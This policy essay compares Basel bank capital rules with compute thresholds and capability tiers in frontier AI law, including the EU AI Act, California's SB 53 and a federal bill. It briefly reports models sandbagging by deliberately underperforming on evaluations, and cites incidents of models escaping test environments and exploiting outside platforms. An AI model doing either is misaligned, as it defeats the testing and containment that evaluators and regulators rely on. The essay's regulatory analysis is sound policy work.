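# Compute thresholds and default capability tiers as a standardized approach to frontier AI obligations

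## Background: bank capital rules and obligations on frontier AI

Several governments now place legal duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Such laws must define which models they cover, and lawmakers have often used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply or a legal presumption arises. Another option is a capability tier, a class of models that share some level of ability and are subject to a set of safeguards. Both let a regulator act before anyone has determined how risky a particular model is.

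Bank regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. Under the international Basel framework, regulators publish standard figures for the riskiness of each kind of loan, and every bank uses them unless its supervisor permits it to use its own estimates. For frontier AI, thresholds and tiers could serve as the standard figures, and developers' own risk assessments could form a separate track that a firm must qualify to use. The comparison helps show what a default rule can do, although it fails in some important ways.

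### What bank capital is for

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Suppose depositors have put in 92 million and shareholders 8 million, and the bank has lent all 100 million. If borrowers fail to repay 5 million, the shareholders' stake shrinks to 3 million and the bank can still repay every depositor. If the losses reach 10 million, the shareholders have nothing left and the bank owes depositors 2 million more than it has. Capital is the funding that absorbs losses before depositors do, and most of it is common equity, which is assets minus liabilities.

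Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), in *Bank regulation and supervision*, stress that equity absorbs losses immediately, without anyone having to decide that it should. They also explain that a thin layer of equity is dangerous because depositors who suspect it has run out have a strong reason to withdraw before others do, which starts a bank run. The world has had more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970. By one estimate they cite, the median crisis in a rich country cost about 35% of a year's output over three years.

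How much capital is enough? The bluntest answer is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposure; the Basel minimum is 3%. It takes no account of what the bank has lent to whom, so a cautious bank and a reckless one of the same size need the same capital. The main Basel rule therefore gives each asset a risk weight, a percentage by which the bank multiplies the asset before it calculates the requirement. The sum of the results is the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the capital ratio is capital divided by that sum. With a minimum ratio of 8%, the arithmetic for a single loan is

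$$\text{required capital} = \text{loan} \times \text{risk weight} \times 8\%.$$

A loan of 100 million at a risk weight of 100% needs 8 million of capital, while a mortgage of the same size at 30% needs 2.4 million. Because the weight is a multiplier, halving it halves the capital this rule requires, which is why banks care so much about who sets the weight. Esho and colleagues use a 30% mortgage to show how this rule interacts with the leverage ratio, a cruder rule that binds in this case because it would require more capital, 3 million.

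A standard risk weight usually depends on a fact that an outsider can check. According to Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III*, the latest Basel rules raise the weight on an ordinary home loan from 20% when the loan is at most half the property's value to 70% when it exceeds the property's full value. The weights are meant to address unexpected losses in bad years, while banks cover ordinary defaults through provisions in their accounts.

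The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on the first version of these rules, Basel I, in July 1988. It had a short list of fixed weights and the 8% minimum. According to the *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Committee's host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), members feared that capital at the big international banks was deteriorating during the Latin American debt crisis, and they also wanted to stop lax national rules from giving some banks a competitive advantage. In 1996 the Committee let banks use their own models for the first time, for losses on traded assets. Basel II, in June 2004, extended the choice to ordinary lending. A bank could keep the standard weights (the standardized approach) or, with its supervisor's approval, derive weights from its own estimates of default risk (the internal ratings-based approach, or IRB).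 In the financial crisis of 2007–09, many people stopped believing the ratios that banks reported, and the Committee's own studies found a worrying spread in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. The final Basel III reforms of 2017 kept both approaches but restricted the use of models. Banks may no longer estimate for themselves how much they would lose when a large company or another bank defaults. The Committee also abolished internal models for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and system failures. An output floor now stops a bank's modelled total of risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the standardized figure. The Committee's start date was January 2023, though the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, notes delays in some jurisdictions.

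Banks started with standard risk weights and were later allowed to use their own models. Frontier AI has developed in roughly the opposite order, with standard rules now being added to developers' own assessments. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, published its own policy for managing the risks of its models in September 2023, when most laws on the subject were still drafts or ideas.

### Frontier models, training compute and evaluations

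*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control.

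The definition covers models that "could" be dangerous because many of the practices that Anderljung and colleagues proposed have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. They left out narrow systems, such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, even though one of those may be dangerous enough, because they thought more targeted rules would suit such systems better. They also admitted that their wording was too loose for a statute. As a first approximation, they suggested looking at models trained with more than some very large amount of compute.

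That amount is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would take about 116 days of continuous work to reach it.

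Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no finding in machine learning research marks 10^26 as the point where models become dangerous. Most of the bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough proxy that would catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the use of proxies, which are common in law, but doubt that this one will keep tracking capability. They also ask whether the total should include failed training runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data.

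Developers can add up the compute they use, but they have to test a model to find out what it can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, or enough of the steps toward it. Evaluators set tasks that stand in for the harm and record how far the model gets. A high score is good evidence that the model has the capability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, partly because some models can recognize a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

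Timing is a further weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time, and some of the worst loss-of-control risks arise during that period. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it is working to become an embedded evaluator, but that does not affect the point about timing.

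Laws and researchers' proposals place several kinds of duties on developers of frontier models. A developer may have to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It may also have to assess the risks of each model, report serious incidents to an authority, or open its practices to outside auditors. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires evaluation, adversarial testing and incident reports for general-purpose models with systemic risk. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) goes further and suggests that a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying a new frontier system. It also discusses stationing some regulators permanently in developers' offices.

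Unlike capital requirements, none of these duties can be scaled up or down by a multiplier. A regulator can double the capital required for a loan by doubling its risk weight, but cannot require twice as much of a safety framework. A law with a compute threshold imposes all of its duties on developers above the threshold and none on those below it, which resembles a bank rulebook with only two risk weights, 0% and 100%. Capability tiers add steps in between.

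### The comparison and where it comes from

An external credit rating is an agency's graded opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Under the standardized approach, banks can use these ratings to set risk weights in countries whose law permits it. The AI counterpart is a capability score, a measure of a model's abilities made by someone other than its developer. A presumptive tier is the capability tier a model is placed in because of an observable fact, such as its compute or a test score, until evidence shows that it belongs in another.

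| Bank regulation | Frontier AI | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard risk weight | Compute threshold or presumptive tier | A weight scales an amount of capital; a threshold or tier brings in a set of duties |
| Permission to use IRB | A regulator's acceptance of a developer's own risk assessment | Supervisors can check a bank's estimates against later defaults; severe AI harms offer few cases to check against |
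| External credit rating | Capability score from a third party | A rating concerns the chance of default; a score shows ability, which is only part of the chance of harm |
| Output floor | Minimum safeguards that apply whatever the developer's own assessment finds | The floor is a percentage of a known figure; safeguards have no common unit |

The comparison applies only to the structure of the rules. AI developers would not have to hold capital, and shareholders' funds would be little help against an engineered pandemic.

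Writers on AI have borrowed from financial regulation in several ways that are easy to confuse. The most prominent proposal of 2026 draws on securities regulation and would create an AI version of FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees American brokers under a federal regulator. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces the idea to a proposal Thomas made in April. By July, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis had called for such a body and the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Tabassi and Duffy. Creating a FINRA for AI would determine who oversees developers, but not whether the rules start from a standard default or from each developer's own assessment.

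Some people also see bank stress tests as a model for AI regulation. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge describes the usual procedure: the regulator specifies a hypothetical severe recession, the bank hands over its data, and the regulator's own model estimates whether the bank would still have enough capital. This differs from both fixed risk weights and a bank's own estimates because the regulator does the modelling. Judge also explains why the first American tests, in 2009, were so rigorous. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, some of which could recapitalize any bank that failed the test and could not raise the money elsewhere, so regulators had a remedy ready when they published bad results. An AI regulator without one might well be reluctant to test rigorously.

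The power to permit or refuse matters most for the own-assessment track, where the relevant precedent is bank supervision. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues for officials with wide access to a developer's internal information and wide discretion to act on it. Under this scheme, the law would forbid a company to train a model above a compute threshold unless it submitted to supervision. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on Wills and notes that in 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. It concedes that finance has widely agreed measures of risk and AI has none, and concludes that AI needs flexible supervisors more than fixed rules. The lack of agreed measures could equally support the opposite conclusion, because it leaves a supervisor little ground for refusing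 a confident developer.

Developers have also adopted the language of supervision. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has begun to receive such access and will publish its risk assessments. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the parallel, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. The last objection is decisive for the comparison with IRB, because a bank supervisor can refuse permission and send the bank back to the standard weights. An evaluator who is there by invitation can publish an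 unfavorable report but has no default to send the developer back to.

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American law regulates many financial firms according to features of the firm, such as its size. They would regulate AI the same way, for example by covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They think a model's training compute is the wrong trigger. Basel combines the two approaches by assigning risk weights to individual assets and applying the capital requirement to the bank as a whole.

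The nearest relative of the full comparison is Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal for a voluntary pilot covering the models that developers run inside their own companies. It matches six Basel III mechanisms to AI counterparts, among them risk-weighted capital. The central measure is

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R,$$

where ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk, *C* is the model's effective training compute, and *A* and *R* are scores between 0 and 1 for how autonomously the model can act and how many users and systems it reaches. A higher result means heavier safeguards, such as network isolation and more frequent audits. Compute here occupies the place of the loan, and autonomy and reach together do the work of the risk weight. A compute threshold uses the same quantity differently, to decide whether the duties apply at all.

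Mehta also proposes a counterpart to the output floor. Because developers could score *A* and *R* in their own favor, any trained evaluator would assign those scores using standard tables, and each developer would disclose its own figure beside the standard one. This is close to a two-track system, except that developers don't need a regulator's permission to rely on their own figures.

Mehta acknowledges the proposal's limits. AI capability cannot be audited like a balance sheet, and no market reprices an AI developer's risk daily. AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years. A central bank can supply cash during a financial panic, but nothing comparable exists for a dangerous model that has already spread. Mehta also raises the harshest objection, that ratios and buffers might look rigorous without the conditions that make them work, and replies that the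 pilot exists to calibrate the measures or prove them wrong. That answer is fair for a pilot but weak for a law, which would attach penalties to the numbers before they had been tested. Of the three factors in the formula, compute is the closest to something a developer can simply count, which is probably a large part of why lawmakers began with it.

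## What makes a rule a standardized default

A law can do several things with a count of training compute, and only some of them resemble a standard risk weight. It might require developers above the line to report to an authority, put the burden of proof on them, or forbid the training run altogether. A standardized default has five properties:

- It depends on a fact that an outsider can check, such as the size of a loan relative to the value of the house, or the number of operations in a training run.
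- It is the same for every firm.
- It applies without permission. The firm doesn't have to ask to use it, and the regulator doesn't have to study the firm before imposing it.
- It errs toward strictness, so that a firm with good evidence of low risk gains by presenting that evidence.
- The firm can displace it with its own assessment, but only once a regulator has approved that assessment.

A standardized default needs to be strict, because firms have little reason to prove they are safe if it is lenient. It also needs to let firms displace it with that proof, because otherwise even safe firms remain bound by the strict rule.

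The *Standardised approach* chapter of the Basel Committee's rulebook, for example, sets standard weights for loans to other banks. In countries that allow external ratings, the weight is 20% if the borrower is rated AAA to AA–, 30% in the A range, 50% in the BBB range, 100% from BB+ to B–, and 150% below that. A bank needs approval to stop using these weights, but it can keep using them indefinitely. According to the Basel Committee's *Joint BCBS-BCG statement on proportionality*, even internationally active banks are not expected to use internal models.

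Basel is less consistently strict. Loans to governments rated AA– or better carry a 0% risk weight, and national supervisors may lower the weight on a bank's loans to its own government in domestic currency. An unrated government gets 100%, less than the 150% for one rated below B–, so missing information does not lead to the harshest treatment.

### Filters, safe harbors, bans and voluntary tiers

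Most scholars who defend compute thresholds give them a narrower role than setting default obligations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models that warrant closer scrutiny, with later tests determining the safeguards. They compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. Unlike a filter, a default also determines what the developer must do until that scrutiny is finished.

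A safe harbor is a set of steps that a firm can follow to count as compliant, though it may comply in other ways. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, contains one. The state may designate federal rules on incident reporting, and a developer that declares it will follow them, and does, meets the state's own reporting requirements (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer has to opt in, whereas a default binds a firm that does nothing.

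The EU's version comes closer to a default. Under the AI Act articles reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, developers can rely on approved codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes formal standards. A developer that follows neither must show the European Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". This looks much like Basel's choice between a standard method and a bank's own, except that the code does not automatically bind a developer that declines to follow it.

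A ban leaves no room for evidence about the individual case. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, use a speed limit to argue that thresholds are useful even though 65 miles per hour is no more natural a limit than 66. A driver cannot escape the fine by proving that she drives well, and an absolute cap on training compute would work the same way. Wills's proposed supervision scheme is a licence rather than a ban.

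Even a law that allows exemptions may lack the fifth property. Arnold and Bernardo note that the firm itself, a third party or a regulator could decide whether to exempt a firm, and that the law might or might not require evidence. Only an exemption that a regulator grants on evidence resembles permission to use IRB. Voluntary tiers resemble it least, since the developer sets the boundaries between tiers, chooses the safeguards for each and can later change both.

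### Four rules against the definition

| | Outsider can check it | Same for every firm | Applies without permission | Errs toward strictness | Approved assessment can displace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel standard weight | Yes | Yes, within a country | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | Partly |
| California definition at 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
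| Developer's voluntary tiers | Seldom | No | Yes | Up to the developer | No regulator decides |

The Basel weight is the model for the definition and, apart from some generous treatment of governments, satisfies it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore classes it as posing systemic risk. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of evidence on the developer, whose duties continue in the meantime. The presumption also gets stricter over time, because as the best models improve, a growing share of the models above the threshold will be well behind them until the Commission changes it. But a developer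 whose argument succeeds leaves the class altogether, while a bank that gets permission to use IRB still has a capital requirement, calculated differently. The EU presumption is therefore a standardized default for how to classify a model, but not for which safeguards it needs.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no developer can rebut the definition. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law also does not err toward strictness. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, but it leaves those models to future legislation. California's threshold determines whom the law covers, but it lacks the second track that would make it a standardized default.

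A developer's voluntary tiers are a form of self-assessment, with no standardized default to fall back on. Under SB 53, large developers must now publish a safety framework, which may contain tiers, and comply with it. This makes any published tiers binding, but they can still differ considerably between developers.

### What crossing the line requires

Even the EU rule, the closest of the AI examples, lacks the graduated output of a risk weight. Suppose a bank has lent 100 million to another bank whose rating slips from the A range to the BBB range. The risk weight rises from 30% to 50%, and at the 8% minimum the required capital rises from 2.4 million to 4 million. If the rating agency is wrong, the bank must hold 1.6 million more capital than it should. Under the EU rule, a training run that ends just above 10^25 FLOP instead of just below triggers all the systemic-risk duties at once.

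Under an all-or-nothing default, a firm benefits from its own evidence only if that evidence is strong enough to overturn the default. The Commission's decision has only two outcomes, so a developer gains nothing by showing that its model is slightly less dangerous than its compute suggests. By contrast, a bank that can show its borrowers are slightly safer than the standard weight implies may need slightly less capital under IRB.

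A larger difference is that a standard weight largely replaces the bank's own assessment of the risk. The bank must still examine its borrowers. For rated loans to other banks, Basel Committee rules require the bank to use a higher weight if it finds more risk than the rating implies, but never allow it to use a lower one if it finds less.

When a model crosses a threshold, most AI laws prescribe a process in which the developer makes its own assessment. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, report incidents, assess and mitigate the risks, and maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. California requires large developers to decide for themselves which capabilities would be dangerous and what to do about them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, made companies above 10^26 operations report how they protected their model weights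 (the learned numbers that make up a model) but did not require any particular protection. In Basel's terms, a developer that crosses the threshold is on the own-assessment track, often before any regulator has approved its methods.

A default that specifies safeguards could apply to every model above some amount of compute. From the first day of training, the developer would have to keep the weights on an isolated network and limit access to named staff. After training, it could offer the model only through an interface that it monitors, and could not publish the weights. Each safeguard would stay in place until a regulator accepted evidence that the model didn't need it. For example, a developer that showed its model gave negligible help with biological weapons might be allowed to relax the controls aimed at that danger while keeping the others.

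Heim and Koessler allow a few precautionary safeguards of this kind to depend on compute, provided that developers can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Compute suits the purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins and have the security ready in time. But Heim and Koessler also hold that a crude measure of risk should trigger cheap, provisional requirements, and that stricter requirements need a higher threshold. Network isolation is expensive. A default that is identical for every firm can also cost some firms far more than others. The rule against publishing weights, for example, would cost almost nothing to a company that already sells access through its own servers, but could wipe out the business of one that releases its models openly.

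### The argument for conservative defaults

The usual argument for a strict default, even one the regulator knows will often be wrong, has three premises: the regulator knows less than the firm about the risk, the firm can produce evidence more easily than the regulator can, and mistakes of leniency do more harm than mistakes of strictness. If all three hold, the regulator should start from the strict assumption and let the firm prove otherwise.

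The premise about knowledge is sound for banks, which know their borrowers far better than a supervisor does. It is weaker for AI, because before training nobody may know what a model will be able to do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic and that the ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger versions, though some researchers attribute such jumps to the choice of measure. A regulator that sees test results from several developers might even know more than any one of them about how a danger tends to emerge. The premise is therefore strongest after training, when the developer has had sole access to the model for a while. Before training, the case for strictness has to rest mainly on the consequences of being wrong.

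The developer is better placed to produce evidence. The European Commission asks developers who contest the presumption for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises them to add details of the model's architecture, size and training data. Developers already have most of this. But they also choose which tests to run and how hard to push the model, and evidence that an interested party can produce easily may not be worth much. A developer trying to escape a default must also show that a capability is absent, and low test scores are weak evidence of that. Proof is easiest for models that are obviously narrow. For instance, the Commission uses an indicative line of 10^23 FLOP to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, yet a model trained with ten times that amount falls outside the category if it can only transcribe speech. For a capable chatbot, the evidence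 could be hard for anyone to produce.

The premise about costs can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that a model above the line is dangerous, *H* the net loss from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards, and *S* the cost of imposing safeguards on a harmless one. A strict default has the lower expected cost when

$$pH > (1-p)S, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{S}{S+H}.$$

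If *H* is 99 times *S*, strictness is the better default once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. The second track lowers that break-even probability to about 0.1% if the developer of a harmless model can prove its case at a tenth of *S* and the regulator judges such cases correctly. The argument therefore depends heavily on the firm's ability to produce evidence, because a workable exit reduces the burden of strictness on harmless models. California offers no exit, so that part of the argument doesn't apply there, and the law's duties have to be justified by how light they are.

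Nobody can measure *p* or *H* for the worst AI harms. Anyone can justify strict safeguards for any model, even one that nobody has good reason to fear, by assuming a large enough *H*, so the inequality cannot be used to decide where the threshold belongs. A low threshold can also cause the mistakes it is meant to prevent. As Heim and Koessler point out, it burdens regulators as well as companies, since someone has to check what the companies submit. An agency with two hundred exemption requests will examine each one less carefully and may exempt a dangerous model. The argument is therefore most convincing for a high threshold that covers a handful of well-funded developers, with a regulator that has enough staff to decide their cases promptly.

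## Compute thresholds in current and proposed law

The US government was the first to attach legal duties to the amount of compute used to train a model, and it kept them for less than fifteen months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about its training plans, its protection of the model weights and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The Secretary of Commerce could revise both thresholds.

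The biological threshold worked a little like a risk weight on compute, since an operation on DNA data counted a thousand times as heavily as one on ordinary text, but crossing it triggered the same reporting duties as the general threshold. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Revoking it required no vote in Congress. State legislators and members of Congress have since written the 10^26 figure into statutes and bills, which are harder to undo.

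### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an indicative threshold for which models count as general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk under Article 51, and its developer must also meet the testing, reporting and security duties in Article 55. Neither threshold depends on the developer's revenue. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or of learning that a training run will cross it, so the duty to notify can begin before the model exists.

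The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class when its compute is below 10^25. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Another criterion is reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission could therefore designate a small model that turned out to be unusually dangerous, whereas California would need a new law to cover one.

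Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission may raise or lower the threshold, and may add benchmarks and other indicators to it. It does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three more months. The Commission can amend Annex XIII in the same way.

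The duties began to apply in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, contained no new compute figure. Its main purpose was to delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring.

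### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classifies a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a foundation model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The company must then publish a short report with each new frontier model, mostly containing basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report such risks. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage,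 in a single incident.

A frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has more to do:

- It must write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and justify any material change in public within 30 days.
- Its report on each new model must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part.
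- It must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
- It must give safety staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

The two classes differ in penalties as well as duties. The law's section on fines, which run up to $1 million per violation, covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and fails to report an incident has broken the law, but that section provides no fine for it. Employees can still sue over retaliation. Even for large developers, the fines are much smaller than in the EU, where a company with $10 billion in annual revenue faces up to $300 million under the 3% rule.

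The revenue test also produces some odd results. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue stays in the lighter class however capable its model is. A supermarket chain's small AI subsidiary could enter the heavier class with its first frontier model, because the chain's revenue counts. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and revenue is a fair measure of what a company can afford, but it is a poor guide to how capable the company's model is.

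Only the legislature can change these definitions. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted version instead has the California Department of Technology review the definitions every year and recommend changes, starting by January 1, 2027. The department took public input until June 1, 2026. The state's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates for the review every January until 2039, and as of August it had no report on file.

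The law directs the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the legal test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favor compute over test scores, although outside verification is difficult when only the developer has the records. The department should also align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

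The aim of the review is more troubling because it sets a relative standard. The department must keep the definition of a frontier model on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the leading developers move on to training runs of 10^28 operations, a review that followed this standard might recommend raising the threshold, which would exclude a model trained with 10^27 operations even though it had become no safer. A bank's risk weights don't shift in this way, since a loan that exceeds the value of the house keeps its high weight even if other banks start making worse loans.

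### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025, with a test that required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the amended act uses California's two conditions, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and registration of large developers has already opened, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee these developers and receive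 their disclosures, but they don't need its permission to rely on their own risk assessments.

Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026 and also effective at the start of 2027. It too uses the category of large frontier developer. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028. Both states put the definitions in the statute, so changing the threshold requires legislation.

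The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that all three state laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good reason to keep detailed safeguards out of a statute, but a weaker reason against letting a regulator write them, since a regulator can revise a standard in months. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the purpose of SB 53 similarly: companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, public bodies check it, and later laws can build on what they learn. They say that which companies to cover is among the questions California still has to work out. On this view, the compute threshold determines who must supply evidence, and standard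 obligations might come later.

### California's proposal for state-set standards

California may already be moving to that later stage. On November 18, 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Governor Newsom had commissioned in September through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The governor's office summarized the report in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report mainly recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors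 without human input. The governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

The recommendations are broader in scope than SB 53 and less exact. The baseline standards apply to "all AI companies", while the independent oversight applies to "powerful AI models". Taken literally, "all AI companies" removes the compute threshold, because it includes even a company that adapts a small model for dental clinics. A standard that such a company could afford would do little about biological weapons, and one written for the largest developers could put it out of business. Legislators who take up the report will probably need one or more thresholds again for everything but the lightest standards.

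The baseline standards matter more than the shutdown power for the comparison with Basel. Standards written by the state would give California a counterpart to Basel's published table of risk weights, which SB 53 lacks. But the governor's office describes standards that companies "must follow", with independent verification, which is closer to a fixed rule than to a default that a developer can replace.

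None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations. The Department of Technology's review of the definitions is also due in January. The department is part of the Government Operations Agency, so one agency may soon be advising the legislature both on which models count as frontier models and on standards that apply to models far below the frontier.

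### Bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It went to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill has one compute line, again 10^26 operations, and then sorts the developers above it by money. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out three cumulative tiers:

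- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model and reports critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months, must also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, undergo a yearly independent audit and register with the government.
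- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed independent verification organization that continuously assesses whether its safeguards are adequate.

The bill would require incident reports within 72 hours, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Spending is a better measure than California's revenue test because it follows the scale of development more closely. But a developer has to meet both conditions to enter a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would have to file only the transparency and incident reports.

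In the bill's top tier, which covers the largest developers, safeguards are adequate when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether the same model meets this test. Standard risk weights exist to prevent such disagreement, so the top tier is the part of the bill least like the standardized approach, even though the government would license the verifiers and approve their methods.

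The bill's rule for updating the thresholds is flawed because it directs an official to consider evidence that the official could not act on. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but never lower them. The Under Secretary would have to aim for the level that best captures dangerous models and developers, and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds.

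Even the bill's emergency power would not cover models below 10^26 operations, however dangerous they proved to be. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas the EU presumption puts the burden on the provider.

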